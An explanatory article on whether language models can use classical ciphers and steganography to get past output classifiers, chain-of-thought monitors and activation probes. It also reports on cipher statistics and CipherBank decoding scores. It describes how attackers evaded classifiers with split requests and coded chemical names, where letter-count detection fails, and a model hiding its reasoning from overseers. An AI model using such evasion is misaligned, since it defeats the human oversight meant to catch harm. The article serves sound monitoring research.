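# Can language models use classical ciphers to get past output monitors?

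## Classical ciphers and what a text monitor sees

A classical cipher is a method of secret writing that a person can carry out with pen and paper, either by swapping letters for other letters or by changing their order. Generals and diplomats used these ciphers for centuries, but a computer can now break most of them in moments. They matter again because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write some of them. The companies that run these models rely partly on monitors, which are automated systems that read text and flag or block harmful material. A monitor that recognises a dangerous instruction in English may miss the same instruction in cipher. Whether it does depends on the cipher, the kind of monitor and who wants the text hidden.

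### The cipher families

Cryptographers call the readable message the plaintext and the enciphered version the ciphertext. The key is the secret setting that determines how a cipher turns plaintext into ciphertext. Someone who knows the method and the key can recover the plaintext.

A Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and wraps round from z to a. The Roman historian Suetonius reports that Julius Caesar used a shift of three. With that shift, "the train leaves at noon" becomes "wkh wudlq ohdyhv dw qrrq". If the letters count as numbers from a = 0 to z = 25, the rule is

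c = p + k (mod 26)

where p is the plaintext letter, c the ciphertext letter and k the shift; "mod 26" means that the count starts again at 0 after 25. Only 25 shifts change anything, so a codebreaker can simply try them all. ROT13 is the shift of thirteen. Thirteen is half of twenty-six, so a second application restores the message, and people on Usenet, an early internet discussion network, used it to cover up punchlines and plot spoilers. Atbash, which began with the Hebrew alphabet, swaps the first letter with the last, the second with the second-last and so on (c = 25 − p). It has no key at all.

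These are all special cases of the simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with the same substitute throughout. In general, the replacement alphabet can be in any order. One traditional way to choose the order is to write a keyword, leaving out repeated letters, and then the rest of the alphabet. There are 26! possible orders, about 4 × 10²⁶, which is far too many to try one by one. The cipher is still weak, because each substitute appears as often as the letter it replaces, so a codebreaker can use letter counts to work out the substitutions.

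Polyalphabetic ciphers make counting harder by switching between several substitution alphabets as the text goes on. The standard case is the Vigenère cipher, which Giovan Battista Bellaso described in 1553 and which later writers credited to the wrong man. Each letter of a repeating keyword gives the shift for one letter of the message. The keyword "lime" stands for shifts of 11, 8, 12 and 4:

```
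plaintext    the train leaves at noon
keyword      lim elime limeli me lime
ciphertext   epq xciur wmmzpa mx ywar
```

In the Caesar version, "qrrq" keeps the letter pattern of "noon". In the Vigenère version, the double o becomes "wa", and the three e's in the phrase become q, m and p. Different letters can also become the same letter, as in "wmmzpa", where the double m stands for an e and an a. Some repeats survive, such as the t's in "train" and "at", which both become x because they are twelve places apart, a multiple of the keyword's length of four. In 1863, Friedrich Kasiski published the first general method for breaking the cipher, which relies on repeats of this kind.

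Transposition ciphers keep the letters and change their order. Writing "the train leaves at noon" in a zigzag over two rows, then copying out the top row followed by the bottom one, gives "terilaeano htanevston". Single-letter counts cannot distinguish this from ordinary English because the letters are the same.

| Method | Key | "the train leaves at noon" |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar | shift of 3 | wkh wudlq ohdyhv dw qrrq |
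| ROT13 | none (shift always 13) | gur genva yrnirf ng abba |
| Atbash | none | gsv gizrm ovzevh zg mllm |
| Simple substitution | keyword "quartz" | oct omqdi gtqstn qo ijji |
| Vigenère | keyword "lime" | epq xciur wmmzpa mx ywar |
| Transposition | two rows | terilaeano htanevston |
| Base64 (an encoding) | none | dGhlIHRyYWluIGxlYXZlcyBhdCBub29u |

The last row differs from the others because it covers encodings, which rewrite text by a public rule and have no key. Their purpose is usually convenience. For example, Base64 lets systems built for plain text carry any kind of data, and Morse code let telegraphs carry letters. Anyone who recognises an encoding can undo it. The same is true of ROT13 and Atbash, so they are effectively encodings even though they are called ciphers.

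Steganography hides a message inside text that looks ordinary. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes how a model could in principle encode content in its word choice, token order or statistical patterns that a normal reader would never notice. It contrasts this with reasoning that drifts away from standard English, which anyone can spot on inspection. Ciphertext is an extreme case of that drift. Coded language is closer to steganography. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested the safeguards of the AI company Anthropic, attackers got models to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent ones. Every word in such a reply is normal English, so a detector tuned to strange letters would find nothing.

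### Tokens and the chain of thought

Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into tokens, which are chunks of characters from a long fixed list. The model receives a number for each token rather than the individual letters. Common words tend to have a token of their own. "Train" is probably one token in most models, while its Caesar-shifted form, "wudlq", is not on the list and is split into several. The same message therefore usually takes more tokens in cipher than in English. A Caesar shift is also a rule about letters, so the model must have learned which letters its tokens contain before it can follow the rule.

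Reasoning models also write a chain of thought, working text that comes before the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text serves as working memory. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a token. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the chain of thought.

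This argument doesn't require the working memory to be in English. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could give its tokens completely different meanings. They expected readable reasoning because models learn from human text and tend to keep writing the same way, but training can change that tendency.

### Five kinds of monitor

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Different monitors use different parts of that evidence, and a cipher affects them differently.

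An input classifier checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier checks the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pair, built at Anthropic by training language models on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content. At each token of the reply, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. The output classifier does not see the prompt, so it cannot use a cipher key that the user supplied there. To address this weakness, Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up coded communication or to make the reply unintelligible on its own.

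Attackers got past both classifiers by scattering a request in harmless-looking pieces across a long prompt, which the input classifier missed, and then asking for a disguised answer. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt that produced it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that advice on using "food flavorings" looks innocent alone, but much less so beside a prompt that made the phrase a code for chemical reagents. The same should hold for a cipher whose key is in the prompt, provided the classifier can apply the key. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the earlier pair because it used a larger model to judge the replies, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first stage that uses less compute and passes on only suspicious exchanges.

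A chain-of-thought monitor reads the model's working text, along with other relevant information, and flags signs of bad intent. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or investigate further. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one leading AI agent typically monitors another, reviewing both its actions and its reasoning. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Reviewing actions helps against ciphers because actions often have to be in plain text. A model could plan a file deletion in Atbash, for example, but it would have to write the delete command normally for the computer to run it.

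The fifth kind does not read text at all. While a model processes each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and an activation probe is a small classifier that works on those. In its simplest form, which Cunningham and colleagues take as their starting point, the probe computes

probability of harm = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of weights and b a constant, both learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that one high-scoring token does not get a whole reply flagged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that researchers first used probes to study what information a model holds internally and later used them as safety monitors. Probes could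 help against ciphers because a model that enciphers a harmful sentence may still represent its meaning internally. Anthropic argues that attackers find internal states much harder to manipulate than text, but that claim is about attacks in general, and ciphers need to be tested separately.

Developers combine these methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal system, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. A later layer may still catch a ciphertext that an earlier one misses.

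### What getting past a monitor takes

A model's skill with ciphers has three parts. The first is reading a cipher, either with the key or by working the key out. The second is writing in one, where the effect of a mistake depends on the cipher. A wrong letter in a Caesar cipher spoils only that letter, while a letter left out of a Vigenère text puts everything after it out of step with the keyword. The third is reasoning in cipher, so that the enciphered steps help the model reach its answer. This is hard to test because, if the model could have solved the problem without writing anything down, a correct answer after a page of ciphertext is only weak evidence that the ciphertext helped.

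A monitor's task also has three parts: noticing that a text is odd, decoding it, and judging whether its meaning is harmful. For some purposes noticing is enough, since an operator can block everything that looks like ciphertext. This produces false positives, because plenty of harmless text also looks strange, such as program code, product numbers and puzzles. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a monitor can decode many disguises, such as Base64, without seeing the prompt. By the same logic, it can decode ROT13, Atbash and all the Caesar shifts. With a keyword cipher, an output classifier has to break the code from the ciphertext alone, which requires a certain length of text, whereas an exchange classifier may find the keyword in the prompt. The coded chemical names show that judging can fail even when there is nothing to decipher.

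For a harmful text to get past a monitor, the model must produce it correctly, someone must be able to read it, and the monitor must fail at whichever of these tasks the system depends on. Garbled ciphertext gets through many filters but is useless. An experiment therefore answers only part of the question if it measures only how well models encipher or only how often filters don't flag the output.

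### The user's cipher and the model's own

Two threats differ in who deciphers the output. In one, a user wants forbidden information and asks the model to deliver it in cipher. The user chooses the cipher, states it in the prompt and deciphers the reply by hand or with a few lines of code, so the model only has to follow instructions. The relevant monitors are the classifiers on prompts and replies. The defender's one real advantage is that the arrangement usually leaves a trace in the prompt.

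In the other case, the model hides its own reasoning from its overseers. No prompt has to contain the key and no person has to be able to read the text, because its reader is the model itself a few lines later, or perhaps another copy of it. Davies and Bearman list five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring: the reasoning must exist as text that the model needs, it must be in readable human language, it must reflect the computation the model performs, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour in it, and monitoring it must add something to watching actions alone. Ciphered reasoning breaks the second condition outright, and Davies and Bearman place steganography under the third. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes a related distinction between legibility, which is whether a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether all the necessary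 reasoning is there. An enciphered chain of thought might contain every step and still be illegible.

Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A model that began writing its reasoning in Vigenère would score near zero, so the problem would be visible, but readers couldn't tell from the score whether the model was hiding something or had merely slipped into a private shorthand.

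The second threat requires a motive as well as a skill. Developers measure part of the skill as "controllability", a model's ability to reshape its chain of thought on purpose. Davies and Bearman collect the latest reports. OpenAI found substantially higher controllability in GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, than in its earlier models. Anthropic found a slight rise in Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found no rise in Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for the length of the reasoning. Davies and Bearman add that a model able to control its reasoning may never use that control to deceive. However, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested leading models before release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are declining, some faster than they had expected.

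OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the rise in controllability to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and to training on text that other models wrote. It also finds that better base models and some architecture changes let models solve more problems without a chain of thought. This second trend probably makes enciphered reasoning easier, since a model has more capacity to spare for the enciphering. It also makes enciphered reasoning less necessary, because a model that can plan in its activations doesn't need to write the plan down.

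## Theory: what letter counts reveal and how much text they need

Most methods for recognising and solving classical ciphers begin with counting letters. A monitor can run the same counts on a model's reply with very little compute and without the key. How much the counts reveal depends on the cipher and the length of the text.

### Frequency analysis

Some letters appear much more often than others in English. In a table from Michigan Tech, e makes up 13.11% of letters, t 10.47% and a 8.15%, while q makes up 0.12% and z 0.08%. The most common letter in a long simple substitution ciphertext therefore probably stands for e. Codebreakers call this reasoning frequency analysis. The earliest known description of it comes from al-Kindi, a ninth-century Arab scholar.

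Letter counts help a solver start on a cipher, though they seldom solve it on their own. In one enciphered passage from Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Gold-Bug", the most common letter is I, the most common pair is XL and the most common triple is XLI. The obvious guess is that XLI stands for "the". The second most common letter, E, is then probably a, because e and t, the two most common letters in English, are already assigned. With those four letters filled in, one stretch of ciphertext reads "Rtate", which suggests "state", and another reads "atthattMZe", which suggests "at that time". Each new word supplies more letters, and the solver can soon read the rest of the passage.

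### The index of coincidence

A monitor's first task is more modest than solving the cipher: it has to work out whether a text has the statistics of ordinary language at all. William Friedman, an American codebreaker, devised the standard measure. Christensen (2019), in *William Friedman's Index of Coincidence*, credits him with turning cryptology into a modern subject by applying statistics to it. The index of coincidence is the chance that two letters drawn at random from a text are the same. If a text has N letters, of which n_a are a's, n_b are b's and so on, then

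I = [n_a(n_a − 1) + n_b(n_b − 1) + … + n_z(n_z − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

The first draw gives an a with probability n_a/N. One a is then gone, so the second draw gives another a with probability (n_a − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying the two probabilities and adding the products for every letter of the alphabet gives the formula.

If all 26 letters are equally common, the index of a long text is 1/26, or about 0.0385. English has a higher index because a few common letters produce most of the matches. The usual figure is 0.067, though it varies with the sample. Michigan Tech's letter frequencies give 0.069, and the sample in the University of Regina's *The Friedman and Kasiski Tests* (2006) gives 0.0656.

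The phrase "the train leaves at noon" has 20 letters. T, e, a and n occur three times each, o occurs twice and six other letters occur once. Each letter that occurs three times adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the numerator, o adds 2 × 1 = 2 and the letters that occur once add nothing. The index is therefore 26/380, or 0.068. Such a short phrase lands this close to the average partly by luck.

In the Caesar version, "wkh wudlq ohdyhv dw qrrq", the letters w, h, d and q occur three times each and r twice, so the index is again 26/380. Every simple substitution leaves the index unchanged, because the formula uses only the counts, not which letters they belong to. The index therefore cannot distinguish simple substitution from English, though it can distinguish both from a Vigenère text. In "epq xciur wmmzpa mx ywar", m occurs three times and five other letters occur twice each, which gives 16/380, or 0.042.

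### Chi-squared and letter pairs

A test that does take account of the letters' names is the chi-squared comparison. For each letter it takes the observed count O and the count E that English would lead one to expect in a text of that length, and computes

χ² = sum over the alphabet of (O − E)²/E

In theory, English text scores 25 on average (one less than the number of letters in the alphabet) and exceeds 37.7 only one time in twenty. With Michigan Tech's frequencies, the plain phrase scores 12 and its Caesar version scores 432. Most of the difference comes from the letter q. Twenty letters of English should contain 0.024 q's on average, but the Caesar version has three, which add 369 to its score.

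| Version of "the train leaves at noon" | Index of coincidence | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0.068 | 12 |
| Caesar, shift of 3 | 0.068 | 432 |
| Simple substitution, keyword "quartz" | 0.068 | 535 |
| Vigenère, keyword "lime" | 0.042 | 256 |
| Transposition, two rows | 0.068 | 12 |

Rare letters such as q also make the test unreliable on short texts. A harmless 20-letter phrase with a single q scores 39.7 from that letter alone, which is enough to fail the test. The theory behind the threshold assumes that every expected count is reasonably large, but the expected counts of rare letters in short texts are too small.

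Transposition passes both tests, so a monitor has to look at neighbouring letters to catch it. In English, q is nearly always followed by u. In a thoroughly shuffled text, u follows q only about 2.5% of the time, which is how common u is overall. *Revisiting Unicity Distance* (Lin, 2024) uses letter-pair models to measure this difference. The model estimates from a large body of English how likely each letter is to follow each other letter. It then calculates the probability of a whole text by multiplying the probability of the first letter by the probability of every later letter given the one before. A long transposed text scores far below an English text with identical letter counts. The 20-letter example is too short for this to work well, because its shuffled version, "terilaeano htanevston", happens to contain the common English pairs er, an, st and on.

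### How a Vigenère text gives away its key length

The Vigenère cipher flattens the letter counts by an amount that depends on the length of its keyword. If the keyword has k different letters and a long ciphertext is written in rows of k letters, each column contains the letters shifted by one keyword letter. Two letters drawn at random come from the same column with probability of about 1/k. Every letter in a column has moved by the same amount, so the column keeps the index of coincidence of English, and two letters from the same column match with probability 0.067.

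With probability 1 − 1/k the letters come from different columns. Pommerening, in *Language Statistics*, a set of lecture notes, proves that letters from two independent sources match with a probability equal to the sum of p × q over the alphabet, where p and q are a letter's frequencies in the two sources. The sum is exactly 1/26 when one source uses all letters equally, and a random shift has the same effect on average. Putting the two cases together gives

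I ≈ 0.067/k + 0.0385(1 − 1/k)

For k = 5 this is 0.0134 + 0.0308, or about 0.044. The approximation is slightly too high because the average of 1/26 includes the case where both columns have the same shift. Excluding that case gives 0.043.

Solving for k turns the index into an estimate of the keyword's length. The University of Regina's version, which also corrects for the length of the text and takes 0.065 for English, is

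k ≈ 0.0265N / [(0.065 − I) + N(I − 0.0385)]

One of its exercises gives the letter counts for a 1,282-letter ciphertext. The index of coincidence is 0.0436 and the estimated keyword length is 5.2, which suggests a keyword of five letters.

The estimate soon becomes useless as keywords get longer. The expected index for a ten-letter keyword differs from that for an eleven-letter keyword by only 0.0003, much less than the ordinary variation between texts. Millichap and Yau (2023), in *An Artificial Neural Network Approach to Finding the Key Length*, tested the formula on texts of 200 to 500 letters with keywords of 3 to 25 letters. It gave the right length 7.4% of the time, compared with 4.3% for random guessing among the 23 possible lengths.

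Friedrich Kasiski's method relies on repeated groups of letters instead. The University of Regina illustrates it with the keyword "safety":

```
plaintext    theweatherinthefallhasthemsweating
keyword      safetysafetysafetysafetysafetysafe
ciphertext   lhjaxylhjvbllhjjtjdhfwmfwmxaxylisk
```

The letters "the" occur four times. Three times they line up with the start of the keyword and become "lhj", at positions 1, 7 and 13. The fourth time, in "them", they span the end of one "safety" and the start of the next and become "mfw". The letters "wea" occur twice, 24 letters apart, and become "axy" both times because they line up with the same part of the keyword. The distances between repeats in the ciphertext are all multiples of six, the keyword's length.

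The distances are also all multiples of two and three, so they narrow down the candidates without always picking one. In another of the university's examples, the repeats are 108 and 18 letters apart, which would fit keywords of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 18 letters. Some repeats are also coincidences. In Millichap and Yau's data, 99% of the texts contained at least one repeated group of three letters, yet removing the Kasiski distances from their neural network slightly improved its accuracy. They explain that someone still has to pick out the true length from all the factors of each distance.

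To test each candidate key length, the codebreaker splits the ciphertext into that many columns and computes the index of coincidence of each one. The true length and its multiples give values near 0.067, and most other lengths give much lower values. At the true length, each column is a Caesar cipher, so the codebreaker tries all 26 shifts and keeps the one with the lowest chi-squared score. If the cipher used scrambled alphabets instead of shifts, each column would be a simple substitution. That is harder to solve because adjacent letters in a column were not adjacent in the message, so the codebreaker can't look for "the" and other familiar groups.

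Millichap and Yau's network combined the whole-text index, the average index of the columns and several measures of how uneven the letter counts were in each column. It found the right key length for 89.2% of texts overall, 75.1% of those with 200 to 299 letters and 97.9% of those with 400 to 500. Most of the ciphertexts therefore contained enough information to determine the key length, but the simple formula had failed to extract it.

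### Unicity distance

No method can break a cipher with too little ciphertext. Three letters of simple substitution might stand for "cat", "dog" or hundreds of other words. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Claude Shannon (1949) calculated how much ciphertext is needed to leave only one sensible reading, and he called this length the unicity distance.

The calculation measures both keys and language in bits. A key chosen from 2^H equally likely possibilities has an entropy of H bits. Simple substitution has 26! keys, so H = log₂(26!) = 88.4 bits. A letter from a 26-letter alphabet could carry up to log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits, but English carries only about 1.5 bits per letter because much of it is predictable. The difference of 3.2 bits per letter is the redundancy of English, D.

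There are 2^(4.7N) possible strings of N letters, and about 2^(1.5N) of them are sensible English. A random string therefore makes sense with probability 2^(−3.2N). Now suppose a codebreaker tries every key, and every wrong key produces what is effectively a random string. The number of wrong keys that still give sensible text is, on average,

2^H × 2^(−DN) = 2^(H − DN)

This falls to one when DN = H, so the unicity distance is

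U = H/D

For simple substitution, 88.4/3.2 gives about 28 letters. At 20 letters, the formula predicts about 22 million wrong keys that give sensible English. At 40 letters, the chance of even one such key is about one in a trillion.

| Cipher | Key entropy | Unicity distance |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar | 4.7 bits | 1.5 letters |
| Vigenère, five random key letters | 23.5 bits | about 7 letters |
| Simple substitution | 88.4 bits | about 28 letters |
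| One-time pad | 4.7 bits for every letter of the message | no limit |

The one-time pad is a Vigenère cipher whose key is random, as long as the message and never reused. Each further letter gives the codebreaker 3.2 bits of redundancy but adds 4.7 bits of new key, so the codebreaker can never work out the key, and every message of the right length remains possible.

The formula is rough for short texts. Pommerening's *Theoretical Security* notes that it gives 1.5 letters for the Caesar cipher, well short of the five or so that an example needs. Shannon worked through such an example by hand, using a passage that begins "creases to". After three letters, four readings were still plausible. After four, two were left, and the wrong one, "pern", was more likely than the right one, "crea", by 63% to 37%. The fifth letter was enough to identify the right reading.

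The figure of 28 letters for simple substitution agrees well with experience, but partly because two errors offset each other. Shannon arrived at about 27 letters by a different route. He assumed less redundancy, about 2.3 bits per letter, which alone would have given 38 letters. He then corrected for the part of the key that has no effect because a short message does not use the whole alphabet. York University's *Information Theory* (2005) makes the same correction. A 30-letter message contains about 14 different letters on average, so only 59.5 bits of the key matter, and with a redundancy of 2.7 bits per letter the distance is 22 letters. Shannon reported that cryptograms of 30 letters nearly always have a unique solution, while for 20 letters it is usually easy to find several.

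Lin measured how long a simple substitution ciphertext must be to have only one possible reading. Lin removed the spaces and punctuation from six English novels, took every passage of a given length, and checked which ones could produce the same ciphertext. Two passages can do so only if their letters repeat in the same positions, as in "eye" and "did" but not "too". At 18 letters, 99.2% of the 2.8 million passages had a pattern that no other passage shared.

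Some of the gap between 18 and 28 comes from what each figure counts. The classical formula counts keys. An 18-letter passage leaves at least eight letters of the alphabet unused, so at least 8! = 40,320 different keys give the same plaintext. A monitor needs only the message, so Lin's way of counting suits it better. But Lin's codebreaker also knows that the message comes from one of six books. At 1.5 bits per letter there are about 134 million sensible strings of 18 letters, nearly fifty times as many as on Lin's list, and rival readings become more common as the list grows. The lower figure is therefore a fair guide for a monitor that checks ciphertext against a fixed list of known dangerous passages. A monitor that has to read any message will probably need 20 to 30 letters.

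### A unique solution can still be hard to find

Unicity distance is the amount of ciphertext at which a codebreaker with unlimited time could narrow the possible solutions to one. It doesn't measure how long that would take. Shannon calculated that a machine testing one simple substitution key every microsecond would need about 3 × 10¹² years on average to find the right one.

Frequency analysis avoids this search by testing the key in pieces. A guess that X stands for t concerns only one letter of the key, but disproving it rules out an enormous number of complete keys at once. Shannon pointed out that 88 tests would be enough if each one halved the remaining possibilities.

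Two ciphers with almost the same unicity distance can take very different amounts of work to break. Simple substitution needs about 28 letters in theory, and a Vigenère cipher with 20 random key letters needs about 29. With 100 letters of simple substitution, the codebreaker has plenty of counts and letter groups to work with. The same length of Vigenère text has only five letters in each column, which is hardly enough for useful counts. Shannon observed that a Vigenère cipher takes much more work to break than simple substitution with the same size of key. Shorter Vigenère keys are easier to break. Five random letters allow 11.9 million keys, and a computer can try them all. A keyword from a dictionary of 100,000 words is weaker still, with 16.6 bits of entropy whatever its length and a unicity distance of about five letters.

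Twenty-eight letters is about six words of English, and any instructions worth hiding are longer than that. A reply in simple substitution, or in Vigenère with an ordinary word as its key, therefore almost always contains enough text to determine its meaning. In practice, the monitor must still detect the ciphertext, and its operator must be willing to pay for solving it.

### Noticing a cipher without reading it

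Friedman's training material covered these two jobs separately. One of his textbooks, which the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) hosts on its website, has sections on determining a cipher's class before it turns to solving one.

A monitor can detect a cipher without being able to decode it. A long message encrypted with a one-time pad is easy to detect because its letters are all about equally common, even though nobody can decode it without the key. A very short message can be easy to decode but hard to detect. For example, ROT13 turns "gnat" into "tang", which doesn't look encrypted because it is also an ordinary word.

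Between these extremes, detection is limited by sampling noise, the chance variation in the letter counts of a short text. Pommerening cut a novel into 2,000 pieces of 100 letters and computed the index of each, then did the same for random letters. He repeated this with pieces of 26 letters.

| Texts | Mean index | Standard deviation | Lowest 5% fall below | Highest 5% lie above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
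| English, 100 letters | 0.0639 | 0.0063 | 0.0549 | 0.0750 |
| Random, 100 letters | 0.0401 | 0.0028 | 0.0360 | 0.0451 |
| English, 26 letters | 0.0606 | 0.0154 | 0.0400 | 0.0892 |
| Random, 26 letters | 0.0401 | 0.0112 | 0.0246 | 0.0585 |

Pommerening describes a codebreaker's test for whether a text is English, or a simple substitution of it, rather than random letters. At a 5% error rate on random texts, the test recognises almost every English text of 100 letters but only half of those with 26.

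For a monitor, by contrast, English is harmless and flat letter counts are suspicious. Suppose it flags every text whose index falls below a cut-off, set so that it flags 5% of English texts. In Pommerening's figures, that cut-off is 0.0549 at 100 letters. The highest index among all 2,000 random texts was 0.0525, so the monitor catches every one. At 26 letters the cut-off is 0.0400, which is also the median for random texts, so it catches only about half. A Vigenère text with a short keyword is harder to spot than random letters because its index is closer to that of English. In practice, flagging one harmless text in twenty would also be too many, so the operator would have to lower the cut-off and the monitor would miss more.

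Pommerening's random texts have an average index of 0.0401, although he proves that the mean for 26 equally likely letters is exactly 1/26, or 0.0385. Across 2,000 texts, that gap is much too large to be chance. The generator seems to have used only 25 letters, since 1/25 is 0.0400. If so, his thresholds are slightly too high, and the index works a little better on short texts than the table implies.

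Noise also interferes with decoding. In the 20-letter phrase, t, e, a and n are tied as the most common letter, so frequency analysis has four equally good candidates for e. This matters less when there are fewer possible keys. Elsewhere in his notes, Pommerening scores each possible shift of a Caesar cipher by how many common letters it produces, and finds that the method works well even on quite short strings. Weak evidence is enough to identify the right key among 26 candidates, but not among 26! candidates.

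### What the theory leaves out

All these results assume a text consisting entirely of enciphered English letters, but a monitor seldom receives one, and the ciphertext is often a small part of a longer reply. The Caesar version of the 20-letter phrase scores 432 on its own, but in a page of 1,000 otherwise typical letters it raises the page's score by only about 9, while the scores of ordinary English pages vary by about 7 either way. A monitor can get around this by testing a short window at a time, but each window has the sampling noise of a short text, and every extra window adds another chance of a false alarm.

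Harmless code and data break the assumption too, and a Base64 file attachment looks as strange as Base64 that hides a message. The expected counts also change with the language. Pommerening's German texts of 100 letters have an average index of 0.0763, well above that of his English ones. A chi-squared test against English frequencies tends to flag ordinary Polish or Turkish, so the monitor needs a table for every language its users write in. Each added table gives a ciphertext another chance to pass as harmless. Russian, Arabic and Chinese also need tables for different scripts.

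The theory also assumes that whoever enciphers the message makes no mistakes. A few wrong letters in a simple substitution barely change the counts. But if a model loses its place in a Vigenère keyword, the distance between a sequence before the slip and its repeat after the slip is no longer a multiple of the keyword's length. That makes the text harder for a monitor to break, but it garbles the rest of the message for the intended reader.

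## Benchmarks and case reports: how well models decode and encode

Language models drop letters, miscount and guess when they work with ciphers. How often they make these mistakes depends on the cipher, the model and whether the model can run code. Two benchmarks from 2025 measured decoding by models that developers have since replaced. The scores are out of date, but they still help show which parts of the task are hard.

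### CipherBank

Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) built *CipherBank* from 262 short English texts that imitate sensitive records, such as passport details and financial data. They enciphered each text in nine ways, giving 2,358 problems that average 134 characters.

Four of the nine ciphers are substitutions: ROT13, Atbash, Vigenère and the Polybius cipher, which replaces each letter with its coordinates in a grid. Two are transpositions. Reverse writes the text backwards, and SwapPairs swaps each pair of neighbouring characters. Li and colleagues designed the other three. WordShift moves the first three letters of each word to its end, so that "Peter" becomes "erPet". ParityShift changes each character according to whether its numerical code is odd or even. DualAvgCode is based on a puzzle that OpenAI published with its o1 model.

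Each prompt contained three plaintexts with their ciphertexts, followed by a new ciphertext to decode. It did not name the cipher or give the key. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the plaintext character for character. Li and colleagues say they evaluated 18 models but list scores for 16. The table gives four of them, in per cent.

| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
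|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | 83.21 | 59.92 | 73.28 | 38.17 |
| Atbash | 75.19 | 79.01 | 58.78 | 3.05 |
| Polybius | 72.90 | 79.39 | 44.27 | 0.38 |
| Vigenère | 1.91 | 7.25 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Reverse | 63.93 | 14.89 | 10.69 | 25.19 |
| SwapPairs | 6.87 | 32.14 | 0.38 | 2.29 |
| DualAvgCode | 4.96 | 50.38 | 24.05 | 0 |
| ParityShift | 58.21 | 12.39 | 12.98 | 1.14 |
| WordShift | 39.12 | 29.90 | 8.40 | 8.40 |
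| Average | 45.14 | 40.59 | 25.91 | 8.82 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, had the best average, ahead of the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1. But o1 beat it on five of the nine ciphers, including DualAvgCode, where o1 may have benefited from OpenAI's work on the original puzzle. The Llama, Qwen and Mixtral chat models all averaged below 1%.

A cipher that is easy for people can be hard for a model. Li and colleagues put Reverse in their lowest tier of difficulty and Polybius two tiers higher, yet o1 decoded 79% of the Polybius texts and only 15% of the reversed ones. Tokenization may be part of the reason, since reversing a word requires identifying the letters in each token.

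Every model did badly on Vigenère. Claude decoded five of the 262 texts, and o1, the best of them, decoded 19. Yet the worked examples were enough to recover the key, because anyone who has both a plaintext and its ciphertext can subtract one from the other. In the earlier example, "the train" became "epq xciur". The t moved by 11 to e, and the next three letters moved by 8, 12 and 4. The fifth letter moved by 11 again, so the keyword has four letters and spells "lime". The models therefore failed at either the subtraction or the decoding that follows it.

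### Finding the rule and applying it

A CipherBank score therefore depends on both working out the rule and key from the examples and applying them correctly. Li and colleagues partly separated these skills by naming the cipher in the prompt in one version of the test. DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 31.81 points and o1-mini's by 14.49, so both models had been failing to identify ciphers that they could apply.

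Claude gained only 5.30 points from the hint. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that chat models struggle with the key and the decoding even when they know the method. Another possible explanation, compatible with theirs, is that Claude already recognised most of the ciphers without the hint.

Even with the hint, the models had to find any key themselves. A user who wants a reply in cipher would supply both the method and the key, so CipherBank probably understates what these models could have done for such a user. Li and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, KOR-Bench, with an easier cipher task that supplies both.

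Exact matching is also a harsh standard. Suppose a model gets each character right with probability p, independently of the rest. It then decodes a text of N characters perfectly with probability

p^N

At the average length of 134 characters, Claude's 83.21% on ROT13 corresponds to a per-character accuracy of p = 0.9986, and its 1.91% on Vigenère to p = 0.971. A text with 97% of its characters right is easy to read, so the Vigenère score alone doesn't show whether the outputs were nearly right or gibberish.

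These random slips don't explain all the failures. Li and colleagues compared texts averaging 70 characters with texts averaging 182. If slips were the only problem, a model that scored 75% on the shorter texts would score about 48% on the longer ones. The average score for o1-mini did drop by about half, from 33.77% to 17.35%, but Claude's barely changed, from 48.70% to 47.85%. Most of Claude's failures must have had other causes, such as rules it had not worked out or particular words it tended to get wrong.

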